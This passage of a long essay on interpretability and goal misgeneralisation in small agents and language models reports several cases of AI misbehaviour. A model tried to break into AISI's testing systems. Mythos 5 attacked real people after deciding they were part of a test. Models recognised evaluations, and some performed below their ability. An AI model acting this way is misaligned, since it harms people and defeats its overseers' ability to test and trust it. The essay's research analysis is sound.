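| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| A probe's directions for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| A probe's directions for agent movement | 20.7% |

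The agent-movement channels scored badly partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. The probes did worse than the channels because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This problem was more serious in Marom and colleagues' classifier, which decoded obstacles from a firing rate that the robot didn't use.

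Once Taufeeque and colleagues knew where the plan was, they could use the weights that connect one channel to another to work out how the network builds it. These weights come in small blocks called kernels, which calculate a square's new value from the old values on that square and its neighbours. Suppose a box stands eight squares to the left of a target, with open floor between them.

1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate the box-right channels beside each of them.
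2. Extension kernels copy this activity one square at a time, rightwards from the box and leftwards from the target. The two ends meet after about four copies, where a path from one end would need about eight.
3. Weaker kernels copy activity from one direction's channels to another's, which starts a turn. As they are weaker, the path turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
4. If the path runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative value. The extension kernels carry this value back along the path and erase the last few squares, so that an alternative can take over.
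5. If two routes compete for the same box, the channels for the two directions suppress each other, and the more active one wins.

The researchers checked the fourth step by turning the negative values at walls into positive ones. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the same change protected a path from pruning in 85.1% of cases in the channels that hold distant moves, but in only 48.9% of cases in the channels that hold imminent moves, where negative values also help to choose between routes.

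Their account was good enough for them to repair a failure. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards and often failed on much bigger ones, because the activity representing a path faded as the path got longer. Strengthening the weights that maintain the plan by 20% let the network solve one winding level at sizes up to 40 by 40. Strengthening them by 40% made the plan for such a level go round in a loop while activity elsewhere changed chaotically.

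The account is still incomplete. It leaves 21 channels unexplained, and nobody knows what makes the network switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can needlessly change its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic method of labelling channels to find path channels and extension kernels in four more networks, most of which also had the competition between directions. But all four had the same design and differed only in their random starting points, so the result does little more than rule out a fluke of one training run. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design, but they do not report that it uses the same algorithm.

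### What a designer would not have guessed

The trained Sokoban network uses the same kernels to extend a path and to erase it, so its parts are less cleanly separated than those of a typical hand-written planner. Someone writing a minimal planner would probably start with textbook parts: a list of positions to explore, a rule for what each move does, and a running total of each route's length.

The network also keeps no record of how long a route is, although a designer would expect it to compare lengths because its training penalised every step. It usually takes the shorter route only because the shorter route tends to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by giving the network two half-finished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in, and finding that it took the longer one.

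An arrow on a square shows where a box will go but not when, so two boxes that have to cross the same square in different directions would clash. The network avoids this by keeping the later push in a separate long-term channel and moving it into a short-term channel once the first box has gone. A designer might not notice this problem until her planner failed.

A person could have invented any of these devices. Searching from both ends is a standard technique, and Bush and colleagues had recognised it from the arrows alone. But a designer had no reason to choose this combination over the many others that would solve the puzzle.

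Taufeeque and colleagues also present the network as the first clear example of an agentic mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. The network certainly does search, and it favours whichever route connects first, a criterion slightly different from the reward. The goal is harder to locate. In their account, the only thing that corresponds to "get the boxes onto the targets" is that paths start from boxes and targets, so an engineer who wanted the agent to do something else with the boxes would not know which part to change.

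### Looking for the goal in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of a network that an engineer would need to change. The network had 3.5 million parameters and was trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

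The network's choice of route was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, and a simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after allowing for the number of steps to it. A planner would have no use for the straight-line distance, since the mouse can't walk through walls, so the network seems to respond to cheese that looks close.

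Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network marked the cheese's position. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could also draw the mouse to a chosen spot, though not reliably, by changing one number out of 32,768.

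Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the channels might equally well record where the cheese is, which a mouse that avoided cheese would also need to know. Editing them redirects the mouse, as both interpretations predict. To find a goal as distinct from a belief, researchers would have to find and alter whatever turns "the cheese is there" into "go there". The channels also don't fully determine where the mouse goes, because moving the real cheese redirected it more effectively than any edit did.

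Networks built like language models but trained only on mazes also form internal maps. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes two studies from 2024. Nolte and colleagues found that a transformer stored a maze's connections in a form that a linear probe could read. Spies and colleagues found internal maze models that affected the network's output.

### A large model in a small maze

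GPT-OSS-20B, a language model trained on general text, is thousands of times larger than the mouse's network. Arghal and colleagues gave it the whole maze partly because language models, including the leading ones, did badly when they were shown only part of one. Even with the full view, its share of optimal moves fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% on the most maze-like ones.

The model's internal map was harder to read than those in the small transformers. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of cells, while a probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7%. The second result is weaker evidence that the model contains a map, because a probe with a hidden layer can compute more of the map itself. The map it produced was also imprecise. On average it placed the goal within two squares of its true position, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls, which any route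 has to avoid.

The map also changed as the model reasoned in text. The probe identified about 75% of cells before reasoning and about 60% afterwards. Accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, but sequences of five or more moves became harder to decode. A researcher looking for a plan could therefore get different results depending on when she probed the model. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, each channel has the same role throughout the game.

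Arghal and colleagues argue that the model acts on its imperfect map, since many of its mistakes would have been correct moves on the decoded map. But averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of its moves were optimal in the real maze and only 82.5% on the decoded map. If the model were steering by the decoded map, the second figure should be higher. They suggest that the probe loses information because it picks a single position for the goal, and agreement between the moves and the map does rise when they allow up to ten candidate positions. But it would rise somewhat anyway, because more moves count as correct when there are more candidates.

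Another possibility is that the model hardly uses this map. A transformer can look back at the text of the maze whenever it produces a word, so it doesn't need to carry a complete copy. The all-layer edits changed the model's moves only when made at the text of the maze or just before the move, which fits this idea.

GPT-OSS-20B and the Sokoban network differ in more than size. GPT-OSS-20B reads text, while the Sokoban network reads a grid and spent its training on the game. The comparison still shows how much the success with the Sokoban network depended on its channels being laid out like the board.

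### Planning a rhyme

Language models plan in some settings. The best-known case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for part of the model. It did roughly the same calculations using 30 million features, many of which correspond to concepts a person can name. The researchers could then trace which features had led to a particular word, and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

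Researchers gave a language model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of its line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme rather than looking for one only at the end. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended with "habit" and reworded the rest of the line to lead up to it. The same kind of edit at any other position had no effect. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a planned word they had chosen, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

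Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model had improvised in the rest or their tool had missed the plan.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude, because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using a method that needs much less computation. They recorded a model's activity at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain" and many that rhyme with "sick", averaged each set, and took the difference. They then magnified this difference slightly and added it to the model's activity at one position in a new poem. Most models switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally succeeded in rhyming.

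The edit also changed the words before the rhyme. One model had written a line about soaring to where "true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "light", it wrote about soaring "bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues found similar effects with questions. A model that will answer "elephant" has to write "an" first, and steering it at the question mark towards a different noun could also change the article.

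They call this implicit planning and conclude that it is universal, which is a strong claim to base on four model families and two tasks. It is also a weaker kind of planning than Bush and colleagues describe. The models settle on a word early and write towards it, so they form and act on something like a plan. But the steering experiments don't show a model predicting where a line would lead and rejecting it, as the Sokoban network rejects a path that hits a wall. Lindsey and colleagues' result is closer to this, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the line began, but choosing between two rhymes takes much less foresight than moving four boxes past one another.

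### What stays out of reach at scale

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing. They call these examples "existence proofs", a term that also fits a working robot. Each example shows that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but not how often the model uses it. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast this with their own work, in which they read the mechanism from weights that apply to every board.

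Analysing trained models has revealed mechanisms that few people would have thought to build. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92 while another computes that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Researchers would have misunderstood the mechanism if they had relied on the model's explanation or assumed that it adds the way they do.

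Agents that work on real websites are even harder to analyse. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about a third as many parameters as GPT-OSS-20B. At each step they gave it a list of the actions available on a web page. Of the 2,071 actions it produced, 32.6% weren't on the list, often because it tried to type in a search box that didn't exist.

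A linear probe could partly predict these mistakes before the model started its answer. Given one valid action and one invented one, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Steering the model's activity along a direction a probe had found corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Per 1,000 actions, that would reduce the number of invented ones from 326 to about 96.

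Aghzal and colleagues had less success explaining the mistakes. They tried adjusting the parts of the network that seemed most responsible, but their best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Sparse autoencoders produced no features that explained the behaviour. Scrambling the list of actions showed that the list mattered, but in about half of the valid steps the model had already used the same page element and could recover it from its own history. The usual solution is to compare two situations that differ in one respect. But when the researchers removed the action the model had chosen, it invented a new one only 38% of the time, and the two runs soon had little in common.

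### Useful or complete

One response to these difficulties is to judge a method by what people can do with it instead of trying to explain everything. Aghzal and colleagues cite Orgad and colleagues, who argue along these lines and complain that few discoveries about mechanisms have led to better performance. Maar and colleagues' steering is a good example of this approach. They applied it to 23 models, whereas the more detailed method requires days of computing on an expensive chip to prepare for even one model of modest size. An engineer who wants the web agent to invent fewer search boxes could reasonably install its correction today without knowing why it works.

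A researcher relying on such a probe would have to be careful about changing anything else. When Aghzal and colleagues rewrote the list of actions as numbered lines with the same content, the probe became much less accurate and the steering lost much of its effect. The direction they had found was tied to the format of the list, and tests on the original format alone could not have shown this. Taufeeque and colleagues' results on larger boards show the advantage of knowing more about how a network works. They could see why the plan faded and which weights to strengthen, even though they couldn't explain 21 of the channels.

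Lindsey and colleagues defend detailed tracing for a different reason: somebody has to think of a hypothesis before a probe can test it. Bush and colleagues had to guess that the Sokoban network would record the direction in which each box leaves a square, and they guessed well because the game is simple. Nobody has a comparable list of things to look for in a model that might be hiding an aim. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their method could easily miss such an aim too, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

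How much explanation is enough therefore depends on whether anyone can check the result. When an agent invents a search box, the error becomes visible as soon as it tries to use the box, so engineers can measure how well a crude correction works and replace it when it stops working. If a model would behave badly only in some rare situation, engineers may have no failures to count, and they would learn little about that situation from a probe that did well in ordinary use. They would need to know something about the mechanism, which researchers can so far explain only in selected cases for models of this size.

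## When a finding in a small agent holds for a large model

Researchers can explain a small network such as the Sokoban player far more fully than they can explain a large language model, so it is tempting to use the small one to predict the large one. Such a prediction rests on four premises:

1. The small agent really shows the behaviour. Other teams should be able to reproduce it, and a duller description shouldn't fit the results equally well.
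2. A particular mechanism or pressure causes it. Experimenters can support this by strengthening, weakening or removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.
3. The large model shares that cause. Evidence has to come from the large model's training or internals, or from a proof that covers agents of every size, as a theorem about world models tries to do.
4. Nothing that comes with scale overrides the cause. The best evidence is the same test on a series of larger and larger models.

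Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be about 41% sure that all four are true. The large model may still show the behaviour even if a premise is false, because something else could cause it.

### A coin in a new place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal.

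In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended. The reward here was correct, unlike the badly written scoring rules that digital creatures evolved to exploit.

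Success rates can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent, trained in the standard way on 100,000 levels, that collected the moved coin 59.1% of the time, but a baseline agent collected it 55.5% of the time. A character running right will often hit the coin by accident, and the remaining difference may only reflect skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Another team reproduced the result that Langosco and colleagues reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), so the first premise is well supported.

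The proposed cause is that the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so the reward never favoured one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues tested this by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. The agents then went for the coin much more often, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But a little variety wasn't enough in a maze version of the experiment, where agents trained with cheese near the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

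*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that near-optimal training allows a wrong goal whenever the situations that would expose it are rare enough. Suppose the coin is away from its usual place in 2% of levels, and an agent that ignores it still hits it in 55.5% of those. If the agent collects every coin in the other levels, it collects 98% + 2% × 55.5%, or about 99.1% of all coins. A training process that stops within 1% of the best possible average could therefore stop at this agent.

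Its remedy is to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. An agent that runs past a coin has high regret in that level, even if such levels are rare. The theorem establishes only what training could produce, though, and Langosco and colleagues' agents did learn from the 2%.

The learning method matters as well as the levels. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving any reward there. In a situation where the standard agent got stuck, this one turned back and fetched the coin.

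### Which goal the agent learns instead

It is harder to say what goal the agents had learned. PPO, the algorithm that trained them, trains an "actor" to choose moves and a "critic" to estimate future reward. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from the game. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference.

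They then replaced the wall at the end with one the character could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal object and some with two in succession. When they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, however, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

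Both teams used PPO to train image-based networks in small mazes, but using one team's results on colour and shape to predict the other's would have given the wrong answer. This may be because Langosco and colleagues tried only one pair of colours and one pair of shapes.

Brown and Young looked for a rule that would predict such preferences from an agent's training. In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level, and the features that the network picks up most readily take the largest share of the increase. Suppose, to choose easy numbers, that the level is 5 and that shape takes four fifths of any increase:

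- After training on a red cross, crosses are worth 4 and red is worth 1. The agent should therefore prefer a blue cross to a red ring. If it reaches one of them, the chance that it goes to the cross is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.
- Now the trainers switch the goal to a red ring. It is already worth 1 because it is red, so its value needs to rise by only 4. Rings gain 3.2 and red gains 0.8.
- Crosses are still worth 4. Offered a blue cross and a black ring, the agent should go for the shape from its first stage of training.

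The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It has 57 parameters, which Brown and Young fitted to 298 agents whose networks had 4.8 million weights each. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect.

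This prediction from simpler to more complicated training succeeded, but all the agents had the same design and were in the same kind of maze. Brown and Young hope to explain how the many stages of a frontier model's training shape its values, but they haven't tested their method on such a model.

### From coins to language models

The third premise is plausible for goal misgeneralisation, because the cause lies in the training signal and language models have training signals too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the people or programs grading a model's answers may reward answers that look correct, and that such answers usually are correct. Some trainers grade each step of the reasoning instead, but the paper notes that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective through a long task. The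 paper makes a reasonable case that the cause is present, but doesn't measure how often it produces a wrong goal.

GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to collect useless keys is the closest match to a small-agent result. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in an agent that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. They trained it where chests were twice as common as keys. When they made keys twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

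The resemblance may have different causes. The small agent had earned more reward when it picked up keys. If Arghal and colleagues' conjecture is right, GPT-OSS-20B had learned to associate keys with progress during its training, perhaps just by reading about games. An engineer would need to know the cause, because changing the rewards wouldn't remove an association that came from text.

### Five features in two dimensions

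The other case began with the observation that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron is for. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions.

They trained very small networks to compress a list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Each number stands for one feature, and zero means that the feature is absent. The network computes

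x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x is the list of features and x′ is the reconstruction. The weights W squeeze x into fewer dimensions, Wᵀ expands it again, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they were absent. When all five were usually present, it kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

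Two features can share one line if they are rarely present together. Suppose feature A points along +1 and feature B along −1, and each has value 1 when present. If only A is present, the network computes 1 for A and −1 for B, and ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so both outputs are correct. If both are present, they cancel out and the network recovers neither. This happens in only 4% of cases when each feature is absent 80% of the time, and in 1% when each is absent 90% of the time. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also adds about 0.31 to each of its neighbours. The network can leave this error in its output or use the offset to filter it out.

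Elhage and colleagues had therefore shown the behaviour and controlled its cause, but they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". There was some reason to expect the same cause in language models, because they deal with a vast number of concepts, most of them absent from any given sentence. Superposition would also account for the puzzling neurons.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how this work led to sparse autoencoders, which auditors use to break a model's activity into features. The autoencoders' designers adopted the idea that a model has more features than dimensions and uses only a few at a time, but they didn't need the pentagons. Anthropic's study of rhyming used a related tool, and suppressing the feature for "rabbit" changed how Claude 3.5 Haiku ended its line. This is evidence that at least some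 features in a large model work roughly as they do in the toy model.

Later work has also limited the claim. The toy model represents every feature as a direction, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* calls this assumption a useful approximation at best, which may break down in realistic settings. In Zhong and colleagues' tests with planted rules, sparse autoencoders did not reliably help investigators. Superposition could still be common in large models even if sparse autoencoders are not good at untangling it.

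Elhage and colleagues had also reported early signs of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tests the link in a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Changing either the amount of superposition or the network's resistance to adversarial examples changed the other. The same experiment isn't possible in a real model, because measuring superposition exactly requires a complete list of the features the model has learned.

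That list also makes the toy model useful for testing methods, because the correct answer is known, as it is for an agent with a planted goal. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the toy model to check a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The method should find one mechanism per feature.

### Causes and circuits

In both cases, the part of the finding that held up elsewhere was a claim about a cause. If training never separates two goals, an agent may learn the wrong one. If a network has more features to represent than dimensions, and most features are absent at any moment, it can do better by letting them overlap. Researchers can check whether these conditions apply to a large model by examining its training data, rewards and size, without knowing any of its circuits.

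The details were less consistent across agents. The preference for colour reversed in another set of small agents, and even within one agent, the actor and critic had learned different things. The Sokoban network's path channels are also unlikely to appear in a network that receives mazes as text. Researchers usually need to check a finding about a circuit again in each new model.

Some findings do carry over from one model to another. Elhage and colleagues note that curve-detecting neurons appear reliably in sufficiently sophisticated vision models, so someone who finds them in one model has good reason to look for them in others. But a shared cause can have different effects. AISI describes a hacking test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, in which the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Pressure to score well may explain both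 this and the simulated creatures that fell over instead of walking, but nobody could have predicted the break-in attempt from the creatures' behaviour.

### What reading and instructions add

The fourth premise is the hardest to support, because a large language model differs from a CoinRun agent in much more than size. To the CoinRun agent, a coin is a patch of pixels that means nothing until the agent receives a reward. A language model has already read about coins, games and what players want before anyone rewards it. When the rewards fit two goals, what it has read may make it more likely to learn the intended one, but may also lead it to pursue something that nobody rewarded, as the keys example suggests.

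A language model can also take on a new goal with each prompt, whereas changing the CoinRun agent's goal means retraining it or altering its weights. The prompted goal can conflict with what the model learned earlier. In *[Interim research report] Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, researchers told GPT-4o to maximise profit in a simulated business. It did poorly in only two tasks, one where the most profitable choices went against the company's values and one where they were illegal. It evidently could calculate profits, so it probably scored low because it avoided those choices.

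### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this kind of gap. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't separate this propensity from capability. A mouse that finds the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37 whether it misses the rest because it has a poor sense of smell or because it isn't very hungry.

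One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model had three, four or five blocks to choose from, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and could measure any block as often as it liked. The measurements were noisy. For an 8 cm block, a single measurement is typically off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 is typically off by about 0.2 cm. Everitt and colleagues also gave each model the separate task of estimating one block's height. From its errors there, they simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured just as carefully in the larger task. The score is

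GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring ability should let it average 17.3 cm, but its towers average 16.6 cm, its score is 1.6/2.3, or about 0.7. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by doing as well as its measurements allow.

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All eight took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The larger task's greater length didn't explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its ability.

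The scores are now mostly of historical interest, since Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025 and left out models that reason at length before answering. A low score also doesn't prove that a model is lazy. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one, though Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support this.

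Most minimal agents can't show a gap between ability and performance, because they can't use the same ability in two different tasks. Vehicle 2b does only one thing. The CoinRun agent can jump over obstacles, but researchers can't ask it to do only that and compare the result with how it jumps in the full game. A designer could add a parameter that controls effort, but she would then be studying a mechanism she had built in herself. A finding that a small agent always does as well as it can is therefore weak evidence about a language model, where a poor result may come from either inability or lack of effort.

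### Models that suspect a test

Langosco and colleagues could move the coin without worrying that the agent would detect a test. The self-copying programs that evolved to hold back under test responded only to particular inputs. A language model, by contrast, can use any information it picks up about its situation to infer that it may be in a test.

In December 2026, AISI reported how often this happened in its pre-release tests of models (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026; summarised in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In one test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

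A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's auditors examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of being in a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of their test conversations, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic and AISI used different tests, so the 43% isn't a share of AISI's 96%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

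Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI systems, raises the worry that a model will behave well only while it suspects a test. AISI's July incident shows that this suspicion can also cause harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

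Good behaviour is harder to interpret. If a language model goes to the coin when someone repeats the coin experiment, it may have learned the intended goal, or it may have recognised a well-known test and done what the tester hoped to see. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals, partly so that they can steer a model's activity during a test. An evaluator could then try to weaken the model's representation that it is being tested and run the experiment again. She would first have to find that representation in that particular model, and she can't learn where it is by studying a small agent.

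## Whether proofs could replace built agents

Some researchers in agent foundations want theorems that hold for any agent, whatever it is made of. They think their subject requires neither building small agents nor analysing large trained ones. Alex Altair argued for this view in *Agent foundations* (August 2025), where he compared being asked about experiments to being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

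### Altair's case against experiments

His argument has four premises:

1. The powerful agents he worries about don't exist yet, and building one to study would be too dangerous.
2. Current AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand, so experiments on them wouldn't help him.
3. Researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms. They lack an understanding of what follows from these laws, for instance how many AI systems would seek power as a means to other ends.
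4. The theory of computation shows that people can gain this kind of understanding without experiments. Theorists also worked out much of what quantum computers could do before anyone had built one.

He concludes that researchers should find the right definitions and prove theorems about them. He accepts that theorists need some experience of the world, and doubts that Archimedes could have discovered the theory of computation. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have, and that researchers today have seen enough agents to discover a theory of agency. He makes this claim only for agent foundations, and says other alignment researchers can learn from experiments on existing models because their questions are different.

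A further reason for relying on theory, given in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, is that people may get only one chance to build a powerful AI safely. The agenda uses proofs to understand how systems behave, not to show that any particular AI is safe.

### The premises after 2026

The first two premises have been harder to defend since July 2026, when AI agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Altair could reply that these were not the powerful agents he had in mind, and the incident supports his view that experiments can be dangerous. But if the phenomenon is an agent pursuing a goal by means nobody authorised, current models show at least a form of it. The institute also learned something about the causes by rerunning the scenario in simulation. If Altair means a different phenomenon, he needs to explain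 how we would recognise it.

The third premise is true in the sense that a learning algorithm, its data and its random starting point determine what a network becomes, but it doesn't follow that anyone can work out the result in advance. Agents trained with the same algorithm in similar small mazes relied more on colour in one study and more on shape in another, and nobody had deduced either preference from the algorithm. One commenter on Altair's post suggests that agency may resemble other complex systems, where people can prove some neat results but have to simulate much of the behaviour to discover it. Observation can also come before theory, as when biologists noticed a regular relationship between animals' size and their metabolic rate, and theorists later derived it from the networks that carry resources around the body.

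Altair may also be wrong about why Alan Turing studied computation. He wrote that Turing wanted to build better computers. One commenter, recalling Andrew Hodges's biography, replied that Turing designed his theory to settle a question in pure mathematics, and Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. Turing needed no experiments either way, so Altair's main point still holds. But Turing's work is a weaker precedent for Altair's plan if Turing wasn't trying to solve an engineering problem.

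### What a theory should already explain

Altair's most persistent critic points out that we already have humans and current AI models to study. If a theory of agency applies to neither, it is hard to see why it would apply to the first powerful AI systems. The critic also thinks people are like ideal agents in some ways but not others. A useful theory, in the critic's view, would explain which ways those are, and finding that out takes observation.

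The critic adds that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. Many other intuitive ideas have never had a neat mathematical definition, and Altair gives no reason to expect agency to be more like computation than like those ideas. Most pure mathematics also never finds a practical use, although people remember the parts that do.

Altair replies that by "experiments" he meant things like training neural networks, not every kind of contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but after more than three years he doesn't have one yet. He therefore grants much of what the critic asked for, and they disagree mainly about how long a theorist can reasonably go without a test.

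A commenter on the earlier agenda had already asked how anyone would know if this research was making progress. Another replied that Einstein noticed something strange about light when he was 16 and took about ten years to develop a theory from it. That is a fair warning against demanding quick results, but a theorist could also spend ten years on the wrong track.

Another commenter defends armchair reasoning more broadly, listing concepts that came from philosophical or mathematical thought, such as Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's account of simultaneity, information theory, and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". The commenter adds that most experiments also lead nowhere, so a high failure rate doesn't discredit theory. The critic answers that scientists had to test and refine such ideas before they could rely on them.

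These two positions are compatible for most of the examples. Schrödinger's prediction suggested what sort of molecule to look for, but biologists still had to find it. Turing's theorems are a better precedent for Altair, because experiments could have shown that they were irrelevant to real machines but not that they were false.

### Working up from simple systems

*“Bottom-up” agent foundations* proposes that theorists start with very simple optimising systems that exist in the world, rather than with an idealised agent that they gradually make more realistic, as they usually have. They would then develop theories of viruses, cells, multicellular organisms, and perhaps societies, before trying to extend the results to powerful AI.

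This work is still theoretical, but there would be plenty of data to test it on from the start. According to the proposal, much of the theory wouldn't apply to AI, but some might, such as the theory of cancer. Each cell in a body could multiply at the body's expense, and the body has mechanisms to stop this. An AI system made of many parts could face a similar problem if some parts pursued goals of their own.

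A small built agent could be one of the first systems such a theory has to explain, much as Krakovna and Kumar tried out their definitions on patterns in the Game of Life. The risk is that some features of powerful agents appear only when an agent can pursue many different goals. A virus, a thermostat and Vehicle 2b would then all lack these features, and even careful study of such systems wouldn't reveal them. A proof suggests one such feature.

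### A theorem about world models

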